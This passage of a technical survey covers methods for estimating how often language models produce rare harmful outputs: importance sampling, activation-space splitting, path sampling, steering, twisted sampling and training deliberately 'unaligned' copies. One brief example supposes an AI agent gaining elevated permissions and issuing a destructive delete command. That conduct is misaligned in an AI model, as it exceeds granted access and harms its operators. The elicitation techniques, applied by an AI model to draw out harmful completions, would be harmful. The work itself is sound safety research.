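A comparison across such a wide range needs a suitable measure of error. Ordinary squared error would depend almost entirely on the most common targets, so Wu and Hilton used Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio R of the true probability to the estimate:

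loss = R − ln R − 1.

The loss is zero for a correct estimate. An estimate ten times too low has R = 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1, or 6.7. One that is ten times too high has R = 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or 1.4. For estimates a hundred times too low or too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6 respectively. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where they are usually the more dangerous mistake.

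If someone thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵, they minimise the expected loss by answering with the mean, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the right number for predicting how many failures to expect. Squared error in the logarithm would instead favour 10⁻⁷, which is fifty times lower.

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it, fitting a, b and c to minimise the loss. After this adjustment, a method that always returned zero would do as well as the best constant guess.

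Both importance sampling methods had lower losses than QLD. QLD did better than the Gaussian fit, which was barely better than a constant. The token-by-token tilt did best on the smaller models and the joint tilt on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens, which a linear approximation misses. Performance also varied a good deal between prompt distributions.

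ARC was still more interested in extrapolation, because it might be more useful for training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause the output and train on them. An estimate from activations could help even when nobody can find such a prompt. ARC also acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two fairly simple tilts.

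The joint tilt is slow because each proposed change requires a model run and a gradient calculation. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick test that discards unpromising changes before the model runs. On the one-layer model, this reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model that is larger than the test models, both versions gave estimates that were far from the measured probabilities and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that with 2¹⁶ model calls the chain rarely reaches prompts that produce targets with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. So although the joint tilt improved relative to the token-by-token tilt as models grew from one layer to four, it may be inaccurate on larger ones.

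### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu object to Wu and Hilton's adjustment of the estimates because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has outside a benchmark. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss scores the unadjusted estimates. It adds up a cost over every value t between the true probability P and the estimate:

loss = P^(α−2) × ∫ |t − P| / (t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Raising the exponent α gives more weight to values of t near zero and so increases the penalty for underestimates. The factor in front of the integral keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at every P. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

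| α | Loss for an estimate ten times too low | Loss for an estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a fifth estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Webb and colleagues had used this method on images, moving them through rising thresholds by small random steps. Tokens can't be changed in small steps, but activations can because they are continuous.

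The method whitens activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts and models each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. It starts with 2,000 of these activations and scores each one by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. Each round keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them, and moves the copies through 900 random steps that drift towards activations more probable under the fitted distribution. Because each round keeps 40%, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

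Each step runs only the model's final layer, but there are so many steps that one estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD and three to seven times as long as with either tilt.

Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions. They also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. The average losses were as follows:

| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
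|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token tilt | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Joint tilt | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,000 | 860 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

QLD now does better than both tilts, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking. Parulekar and Liu corrected the code and dropped the adjustment of the estimates at the same time, so the averages don't show how much each change contributed. The tilts' losses also depend heavily on how often they return zero. With α = 2 and the value of ε used here, a single estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton's finding about model size still holds, with the token-by-token tilt doing better than the joint tilt on the one-layer model and worse on the four-layer model.

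Whether QLD or splitting performs better depends on the penalty for underestimation. When errors in both directions are penalized equally, splitting is clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal to QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD is much better on all three. QLD's estimates are usually too high, and at α = 2 the penalty is only 5.9 for an estimate a thousand times too high but 992 for one a thousand times too low. A few severe underestimates are therefore enough to give splitting a high average penalty.

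Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer QLD, while those worried about false alarms may prefer splitting. But QLD's tendency to overestimate isn't evidence that it's a better method, since multiplying another estimator's answers by a constant gives the same protection. A better argument for QLD is that its errors vary less from token to token, which makes a constant correction more useful.

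In absolute terms, all these losses are high. At α = 1.5, splitting's average loss of 17 on the one-layer model is about what a hundredfold error on every token would give. The true probabilities were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Someone who knew only this could answer 10⁻⁷ every time and get an average loss of about 4.6, lower than any estimator achieved. At α = 2, a constant answer of about 10⁻⁶ would give a loss of 2.4, also lower than any estimator's. In practice nobody would know the range in advance, but Wu and Hilton's adjustment supplies this kind of information. Their results therefore show how well each method distinguishes rarer tokens from less rare ones, but give little indication of how accurate its unadjusted estimates are.

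Noise in the measured probabilities also affects the comparison. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage is concentrated among targets with probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻⁷, where it had the lower loss on all three models. Above that, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

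### Why splitting sometimes gives far too low an answer

The splitting method estimates the probability of the target under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the distribution that real prompts produce. Parulekar and Liu tested how much this matters using 12 targets from the hexadecimal prompts, the type of prompt on which the method did worst. With a Gaussian, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the standard Student-t distribution, only one was, and with even heavier tails, none were. The choice of distribution made little difference for code fragments or English words.

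The standard version also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, an even stronger assumption than QLD's. Allowing several coordinates to be extreme together removed the one remaining severe underestimate for the hexadecimal prompts, though a change in one token out of 12 is weak evidence. With any smooth distribution, the sampler may also count extreme activations that no sequence of tokens can produce.

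Running the method again would not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the runs for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. But across tokens, the error in the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the prompts.

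## How can a language model's outputs be tilted towards rare completions?

When the prompt stays fixed and the sampler draws every token at random, what varies is the completion, the text that follows the prompt. Give each completion x a score φ(x), such as its number of bad tokens. The tilted distribution over completions is then

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = E[exp(λφ)],

where p(x) is the model's own probability of the completion and E averages over ordinary completions. A positive λ makes high scores common and a negative λ makes low scores common. Two completions with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so a tilted sample also shows how the model would most probably reach that score by itself.

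### Why the next token depends on the future

A language model writes from left to right, but the score belongs to the finished text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call such a target "non-causal". To draw from it one token at a time, a sampler needs to know, for every partial text, the average of exp(λφ) over all the ways in which the text might continue. Call this average h. The next token v must then have probability

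p(v | text so far) × h(text so far + v) / h(text so far).

This correction is the Doob transform. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this for a sampler that keeps only the completions in a required set. For that sampler, h is the probability that the finished text will be in the set.

In principle one could calculate h backwards from the finished texts, because the h of a partial text is the average of the h values one token later, but there are far too many texts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts for GPT-2. It also points out that if h is the probability of eventually failing, the value of h before the first token is the failure probability. Building an exact sampler would therefore require already knowing the probability that the sampler is supposed to help estimate.

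Independent bad tokens are an exception because the correction for the next token is the same after every partial text, so multiplying the odds of each bad token by 5.21 was enough. In general, tilting each token separately can even shift the first token's probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose a model begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. If the score is the log-probability and λ is 1, tilting squares the probability of each completion. The ten completions that start with A then have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.4² = 0.16 for B, so B comes first 82% of the time. Squaring and renormalising each token's probabilities separately, as a low sampling temperature does, instead makes A come first 69% of the time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the exact next-token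 formula for this kind of tilt, which includes a sum over all possible continuations.

Zhao and colleagues train auxiliary functions to approximate h. Dorman and colleagues avoid h altogether by changing finished texts.

### Cutting a text and regrowing it

Their method, transition path sampling, comes from the simulation of molecules. It's a form of the Metropolis algorithm in which each step rewrites the end of the current completion:

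1. Choose a random position in the completion and delete everything after it.
2. Let the unaltered model write a new ending.
3. Calculate the new score φ′ and compare it with the old score φ.
4. Accept the new text with probability exp(λ(φ′ − φ)), or with certainty if this number exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old text.

The rule is simple because the model itself generates the proposals. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio contains the probabilities of the old and new endings twice, once in the tilted target and once in the proposal, and these cancel, as does Z. If the two texts differ in length, the ratio also includes the old length divided by the new one. Anyone who can get a model to continue a partial answer can therefore run the method without access to the weights or token probabilities.

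With λ = 1.65, the tilt from the bad-token example, the chain always accepts an ending that adds a bad token and accepts one that loses a bad token 19% of the time. Only about 1% of attempts to completely rewrite a text with five bad tokens succeed, because the replacement typically has about one. The early part of a completion changes slowly because a cut rarely falls there, and when one does, the new text loses nearly everything that made the old one unusual, so the chain usually rejects it. Dorman and colleagues suggest that models trained to fill in the middle of a text could reduce this problem.

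A strong tilt makes this problem worse, so the tilt is raised gradually. Each chain starts from an ordinary completion and runs for 40,000 steps at each of ten increasing values of λ. Each stage starts from the last text of the previous stage. Separate chains use negative values of λ to reach the other tail.

### Joining the samples into one distribution

The result is a set of samples from many tilted distributions, each with an unknown constant Z(λ). The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), also from molecular simulation, estimates the constants and combines the samples. It treats the whole pool as draws from a mixture in which a fraction α_j comes from tilt λ_j. The importance weight of a completion is then

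w(x) = 1 / Σ_j α_j exp(λ_jφ(x)) / Z(λ_j),

where the sum covers the whole fraction to its right. The model's probability p(x) has cancelled, so the weight depends only on the score. Each Z(λ_j) must in turn equal the average of w(x) exp(λ_jφ(x)) over the pool. This gives one equation per tilt, and a computer solves them together, with Z(0) = 1. The probability that the score falls in a given range then follows as in any importance sampling.

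Ordinary sampling measures how often moderately high scores occur. A weak tilt measures how much rarer slightly higher scores are, and each stronger tilt extends the estimate to still higher scores. Neighbouring tilts can be compared only if they produce some of the same scores, so Dorman and colleagues check that each pair overlaps sufficiently.

Including ordinary samples in the pool also limits the weights. If ordinary samples make up a fraction α₀ of the pool, the denominator of each weight is at least α₀, so no weight can exceed 1/α₀. This limit was about 35 in the experiment. The weights had no such limit in the |x| ≥ 5 example, where the proposal was centred at 5. But limiting the weights doesn't help the estimate if no chain visits a region.

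### What the TinyStories experiment found

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Every completion had 100 tokens and followed the same prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. One score was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

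4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

An index value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The researchers capped the index at 15. A high value counts as a failure because the model is meant to write text that small children can read.

For each score, they compared two sampling methods, each generating about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million completions. Transition path sampling produced about eight million, because each step rewrites only 50 tokens on average. They used MBAR to combine those that passed the convergence checks with 200,000 ordinary samples.

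Direct sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in a few million. Dorman and colleagues estimate that some of the tilted samples had properties that occur once in a hundred trillion direct samples. Finding one such completion by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁶ tokens, roughly what Google's models processed in ten months at their 2025 rate. Both distributions were far from Gaussian. In tests with four other prompts, the tilted samples reached further into the tails than direct samples did, with one exception at the low end of the readability index.

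The accuracy of the smallest estimates is less clear. The researchers calculated 96% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole chains, and in the tails these were much narrower, relative to the estimate, than the intervals from direct sampling. They also discarded the first tenth of each chain and every tilt at which separate chains disagreed too much. But when they doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. The changes were often about as large as the half-width of the confidence interval, so the intervals omit a source of error about as large as the one they measure.

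Nobody knows the true probabilities in those tails. Yang and colleagues tested the sampler on events whose probabilities they had calculated independently, limiting its computation based on how much their own method used. It found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Each event was the appearance of a particular token, which gives a chain that rewrites endings fewer intermediate steps towards its target than a readability score does.

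In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow Markov chain by redistributing computation among completions while the model is still writing them. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 completions, each representing a thousandth of the probability, and ten of them look promising for the rare event. The algorithm copies those ten at random until there are 500, reduces the other 990 to 500, and divides each group's total probability equally among its members. Each promising completion now represents a probability of 0.00002, and each ordinary one 0.00198. If 100 of the promising completions end in the rare event, they contribute 0.002 to the estimate. Direct sampling would have found about two such completions with the same amount of computation.

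This estimate is correct on average however the algorithm groups the texts. Estimates from a Markov chain stopped after finitely many steps don't have this guarantee. The grouping affects only the variance, which is lowest when the texts in a group have similar chances of failing later. That chance is h again, but the algorithm needs only a rough guess of it, which Liu and colleagues take from the model's internal activations. The same samples can be reused with a different definition of failure.

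### Repetition loops

Dorman and colleagues found that in many of the least readable completions, the model had fallen into a loop. In one, the name of a friend of the rhinoceros began "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" soon filled the rest of the text. The readability index partly explains this result. A story of 60 words in six sentences, averaging four letters per word, scores about 2.4. Adding one "word" of a hundred letters raises the score to 9.9.

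Over most of the distribution, less readable texts were slightly less probable, but the model also gave high log-probabilities to the loops, which had extreme readability scores. No text in the training data looks like these loops. The researchers suggest that on unfamiliar text the model falls back on simple patterns that favour repetition.

A text that loops can have a much higher log-probability than a typical ordinary text, even though loops are rare as a group, because there are vastly more ordinary texts. If ordinary tokens have a probability of about 0.3, a particular ordinary text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². A text of the same length that enters a loop after 30 tokens and then repeats itself with probability 0.95 per token has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

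Still, a loop is a relatively likely way to reach an extreme score. Suppose the model enters one with probability one in a million. Fifty repetitions, each with probability 0.95, then reduce the probability only by a further factor of 13. Reaching a similar score by replacing 20 short words with long ones, each five times less likely, would reduce it by a factor of 10¹⁴. In the bad-token example, the most probable failure spread the bad tokens evenly through the text, but when each token depends on earlier ones, one unlikely step can make all the later ones likely.

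Loops are therefore a good candidate for the dominant failure path of this model and this score, but the experiment doesn't establish that they are. Chains with a strong tilt often became stuck in repetitive texts, which may have made loops overrepresented among the samples. A dominant path is also defined in a limit, and the experiment used only one text length. To settle the question, one would have to use the MBAR weights to estimate loops' share of the tail probability and check whether it approaches 1 as texts become longer or the threshold rises.

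The finding is still useful in practice, because a program can count repeated tokens during generation and stop a loop early, whereas the readability index requires a finished text.

### Training with rewards is also a tilt

Developers already tilt language models on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward r(x), and further training raises the average reward. A penalty keeps the trained model q close to the original model p. Training aims to maximise

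E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another name for the relative entropy of q from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Take the tilted distribution with the reward as the score and λ = 1/β. By definition, ln p_λ(x) = r(x)/β + ln p(x) − ln Z, so r(x) equals β ln(p_λ(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ p) = β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ p_λ).

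The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p_λ and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a version of this proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists knew the result long before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior and the exponential of the reward as evidence.

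The formula gives the failure rate that would remain after ideal training. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 10⁻³ before training and receive a reward 1 lower than other answers. With β = 0.1, training multiplies their probability by about e⁻¹⁰, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Their probability stays above zero as long as the rewards are finite. If the reward model mistakenly gives one in a hundred harmful answers the same reward as harmless ones, those answers keep their original probability of 10⁻⁵ and make up nearly all the remaining failures.

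Real training only approximates this optimum. To reach it exactly, the network would have to learn h for every partial text, because the exact next-token probabilities are again those of the Doob transform. The objective also barely penalizes errors in the probabilities of rare events. If the ideal probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁹ and the trained model's is 10⁻⁶, the relative entropy between them can be as small as 6 × 10⁻⁶, which lowers the objective by only β times that amount. The trained model's failure rate can therefore be a thousand times the ideal rate without any visible effect on training.

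### Does the theory apply to longer and longer texts?

A tilted distribution exists for texts of any fixed length. A large deviation principle also requires the probability of an untypical average score to shrink exponentially as the text grows. *Giant leaps and long excursions* (Jack and Harris, 2020) lists conditions under which this holds for a random process. The process must have finitely many states, and its next state must depend only on the current one, by rules that don't change over time. It must be able to reach each state from any other without being locked into a fixed cycle, and each step's contribution to the average must depend only on the states before and after it. The cumulant generating function is then the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a tilted transition matrix. *Large deviation properties for pattern statistics in primitive rational models* (2023) proves a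 similar result for the number of times a symbol occurs in a random word from a finite-state model.

A language model formally meets similar conditions if each new token depends only on the last K tokens, its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the contents of this window as the state and shows that the model has a unique long-run distribution. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about T^K states. The paper's bound on how long the starting text affects the output depends on ε, the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps. Since these probabilities add up to 1, ε can't exceed T^(−K), which is 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ for 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000. The true convergence may be much faster, but the bound is too loose to be useful for any text that a model will ever write. Most answers also end before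 they fill the window, so every token can still depend on the prompt and everything after it.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that models' predictions of English text keep improving as the context gets longer. This implies that distant parts of a text are correlated, though not necessarily that one directly influences the other.

Jack and Harris study a random walk with memory, whose steps are +1 or −1 with probabilities (1 ± aq)/2, where q is the average of all the steps so far. With a = 0.7, a large deviation principle still holds at the usual speed t, the number of steps, but the rate near q = 0 grows like |q|^3.3 instead of q². For an average of 0.1 after 10,000 steps, the exponent in the probability is about 0.2 with memory and 50 without it. The most likely way for a large deviation to occur is for the walk to move almost entirely in one direction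 for a sizeable fraction of the time at the start and then drift slowly back. If the steps are Gaussian, so that a single step can be very large, the walk instead takes very large steps at the beginning. The speed then falls from t to t^0.6, so taking ten times as many steps multiplies the exponent by about four instead of ten.

Each token can add at most one to a count of bad tokens, but an early change of context can affect all the tokens that follow. Suppose one text in a million slips at the start into a style in which 6% of tokens are bad, and stays there. Nearly all of these texts will exceed the 5% threshold however long they become, so the failure probability never falls much below 10⁻⁶ and the rate at the threshold is zero. With independent tokens, the failure probability for 1,000 tokens was 10⁻¹⁸.

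One bound holds however much each token depends on earlier ones. If no context ever raises the probability of a bad token above 0.01, the average of exp(λ × number of bad tokens) is at most (0.99 + 0.01e^λ)ⁿ, as if the tokens were independent, and the probability of failure is at most exp(−0.0413n). So if long texts fail much more often than this, nearly all the failures must involve contexts where the probability of a bad token exceeds 0.01. The failure probability then depends mainly on how often a text enters such a context and how long it stays there. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves a weaker result that doesn't require a limit on the probability of bad tokens: the average of a bounded quantity over a generated text approaches the average of its expected values, each calculated from the text so far.

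## Can an altered model make rare completions easier to sample?

Path sampling leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites the ends of its texts. Another option is to alter a copy of the model so that it fails often, then use the copy as the proposal for importance sampling. Both models assign a probability to every token, so anyone with access to both can calculate a text's importance weight exactly, with no unknown normalising constant.

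A useful proposal distribution has to change many token choices together, and nobody could list the right changes for every possible partial text. But a single adjustment to the network's weights or activations changes its predictions after every partial text at once. It is hard to find an adjustment that makes failures common without distorting them.

### Frequent failures in the right proportions

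Yang and colleagues split the error of such an estimate into two parts. Let r be the share of the copy's texts that fail and N the number of texts. The squared relative error is then

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The term (1 − r)/r is large when the copy seldom fails. D measures how much the copy's distribution over failing texts differs from the original model's. If a is a failing text's share of the total failure probability under the original model, and b is its share under the copy, then D is the average of (a/b − 1)² over the copy's failures. It is zero only if the copy multiplies every failing text's probability by the same factor. In plain sampling, D is zero and r is the failure probability P, which gives the usual 1/(NP) when P is small.

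Suppose a model can fail with an ordinary phrasing, which accounts for 90% of P, or an odd one, which accounts for the other 10%. An altered copy fails in half of its texts but uses the ordinary phrasing in only one of every 10,000 failures. D is then about 8,100 and the bracket about 16,200. For a second copy that fails in only 1% of its texts but keeps the original 9-to-1 ratio of phrasings, the bracket is 99. Reaching the same relative error therefore takes about 160 times as many texts from the first copy, even though it fails fifty times as often.

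In 95% of runs with 1,000 texts, the first copy never produces the ordinary phrasing, and the estimate is about P/10. In most of the other runs, the ordinary phrasing appears once, with a weight of 18,000P, and the estimate is about 18P. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. The one-sided proposal in the |x| ≥ 5 example had the same problem. A researcher who looked only at a typical run would see hundreds of failures with nearly equal weights.

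### How weights grow unstable with length

The weight of a text is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose every token is a choice between two words that are equally likely under the original model, and the choice has no bearing on whether the text fails. Suppose also that the altered model shifts the odds to 60:40. Each token then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.042 per token.

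| Tokens | Typical weight | Factor by which the shift multiplies the texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 59 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 700 million |

The typical weight is far below the average because rare texts supply most of the average. About half of the original model's 500-token texts use the favoured word no more than 250 times. The copy writes such a text about four times in a million, but these texts account for half of the average weight. A sample of a few thousand texts will usually contain none of them, so the estimate will be far too low.

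### Steering a model's activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but also moves the steered model further from the original, which makes the importance weights more variable. Two other settings limit this effect.

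One setting mixes the models, so that each token's probability is α times the original's plus 1 − α times the steered model's. Each token can then multiply the weight by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5 that limit is 2, so the weight can still reach about 10³⁰ over 100 tokens. The other setting switches back to the original model after a fixed number of tokens, and every later factor is exactly 1. If α = 0.5 and the switch comes after ten tokens, the weight cannot exceed 1,024, however long the answer is. Switching suits failures that depend largely on how an answer begins, for example on whether the model refuses a request.

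To choose the settings, the researchers generate trial answers under random settings and keep the harmful answers. They then pick the settings that give these answers the highest average log-probability, with each answer weighted by its importance weight. Up to a constant, this minimises the relative entropy of the ideal proposal from the candidate proposal. The criterion strongly penalises a candidate that gives low probability to a common kind of harmful answer, but only if the trial answers include an example of that kind. The researchers choose the settings once, using a tenth of the queries, and apply them to all the queries.

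The main test used five safety-trained models and 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. A separate model judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it answered each query 10,000 times, sampling its tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Many queries therefore have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, which a single answer would almost never reveal.

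Estimates from the steered models generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues give the example of estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two models responded to harmless but leading questions with flattery or invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

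At 10⁻⁴, however, the reference is unreliable, because 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one harmful answer on average. The comparison also leaves out queries with a reference of zero. It therefore includes a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ only if at least one of the sampled answers was harmful, which makes the reference at least ten times too high. For some queries the method returned far smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to the model Phi-4. Harmful answers to these queries may be extremely rare, or the steered model may have produced them in ways the original almost never would.

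Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can be wrong and that the method needs access to the model's internals. Judging errors matter more as failures become rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will be about 10⁻⁴ even if the model never fails.

### Correcting the weights during generation

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, deals with unstable weights by selecting among partial texts. It relies on a learned function ψ, called a twist, that approximates h, the chance that a partial text will end in failure. The method keeps K partial texts and repeats three steps:

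1. Add a token to each text, drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give each text the weight (p/q) × (new ψ/old ψ), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the added token.
3. Draw K texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

At the last token, the actual outcome (1 for failure, 0 otherwise) replaces the new ψ. The estimate is the product of the average weights from all the steps. The values of ψ cancel along each text, so even a badly wrong ψ leaves the estimate correct on average and only increases its variance.

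In the two-word example, where the true average weight is 1, estimating it from 1,000 independent texts of 500 tokens gives a relative error of more than 800. Resampling the texts after every token reduces the error to about 0.15, because each step averages over all 1,000 texts before the next factor is applied. The improvement is this large only because the choices in the example are independent. In a real text, resampling early can discard the openings that would have led to failure.

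To learn ψ, the program raises its value on partial texts taken from failures and lowers it on those the sampler currently tends to produce. This requires examples of failure, which are hard to find when the event is very rare. Zhao and colleagues can also use weighted samples from their own sampler as approximate examples, which helps when the score is graded but not when no sampled text has failed. Yang and colleagues tried ranking partial texts by looking two tokens ahead, without a learned ψ. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because repeated selection left copies of only a few openings.

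### A test of both methods on the same event

Liu and colleagues compared twisted sampling and steering with their own weighted ensemble method, which always samples from the original model. They estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would continue a prompt with text that a classifier rated as toxic. About a million ordinary completions gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 13 toxic texts. Each method's estimate used 14,336 samples. The plain-sampling row below follows from the reference probability, and the last row shows the most efficient version of the weighted ensemble in the comparison.

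| Method | Toxic samples | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.001% | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted sampling | 45% | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| Steering | 45% | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble | 77% | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

Twisted sampling and steering made nearly half of the samples toxic, yet their estimates varied more than those from plain sampling. Their remaining error must therefore come mostly from uneven weights. They were much better at avoiding estimates of zero, which were rare for them but usual for plain sampling. A few very high estimates can dominate the standard deviation, and with only a few dozen runs per method, the standard deviations are uncertain.

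The researchers also changed the definition of the event after sampling. For a second prompt, both methods estimated the original probability to within 8%. When a lower classifier threshold raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, the proposals' estimates from the same samples were about 60% too low, because those samples were concentrated on the most toxic texts and underrepresented the milder ones that now counted. Four versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 14%. Building new proposals for the wider event might have removed the difference, but would have required more computation.

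### Training the copy with a surrogate

Yang and colleagues need no examples of failure because they train the copy's weights on a surrogate, a graded signal that rises as failure becomes more likely. They call the method Iterative Unalignment, although they test it on events such as the appearance of a particular token. For that event, the surrogate is the log-probability the copy gives the token, averaged over positions. It can guide training even when the token has never appeared.

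A surrogate need not match the failure exactly. Suppose the failure is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that responds only to the delete command would also favour attempts without the permissions. These false positives waste samples but don't bias the estimate, because samples are still counted using the exact definition of failure. A surrogate that misses some types of failure is more dangerous, because training may make those failures less likely to be sampled and give them very large importance weights.

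Training maximises the surrogate minus a penalty, the relative entropy of the copy's next-token predictions from the original's, summed over all positions. This resembles the objective of RLHF, whose optimum is an exponential tilt, but only approximately, because the surrogate depends on the copy's own predictions. If the penalty is too weak, the copy produces the event in only a few ways, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. The program therefore strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and relaxes it otherwise.

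The penalty does not target D directly because a batch of samples gives a misleading estimate of it. In the example with two phrasings, a batch of 128 texts contains about 64 failures and almost certainly no instance of the ordinary phrasing, so D would appear to be zero when it is 8,100. Relative entropy measured from the copy's side depends mainly on the texts the copy produces, so a batch can show when the copy concentrates too heavily on them.

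### How accurate the trained copies were

Testing such a method requires events whose true probabilities are known. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues generated about a million ordinary completions and, in each one, added up the model's probability of producing the token next at every position before its first appearance. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears, and even completions without the token contribute to it. For a token with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹, the relative error was 0.74%. Plain sampling would have needed nearly five trillion completions for the same accuracy. These events therefore don't require an altered model, but they can test a method meant for events without such a shortcut.

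The accuracy standard required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/P completions to meet it, mainly to avoid returning zero. For ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, in 50-token completions from GPT-2 Small, plain sampling needed about 92 million completions on average, while the trained copies needed about 1,100. Including training, the average computing time fell from more than 24 days on one graphics processor to 37 minutes, a speedup of about 950 times. For tokens in this range, the average speedup stayed above 800 times at every completion length and accuracy level shown, including stricter levels.

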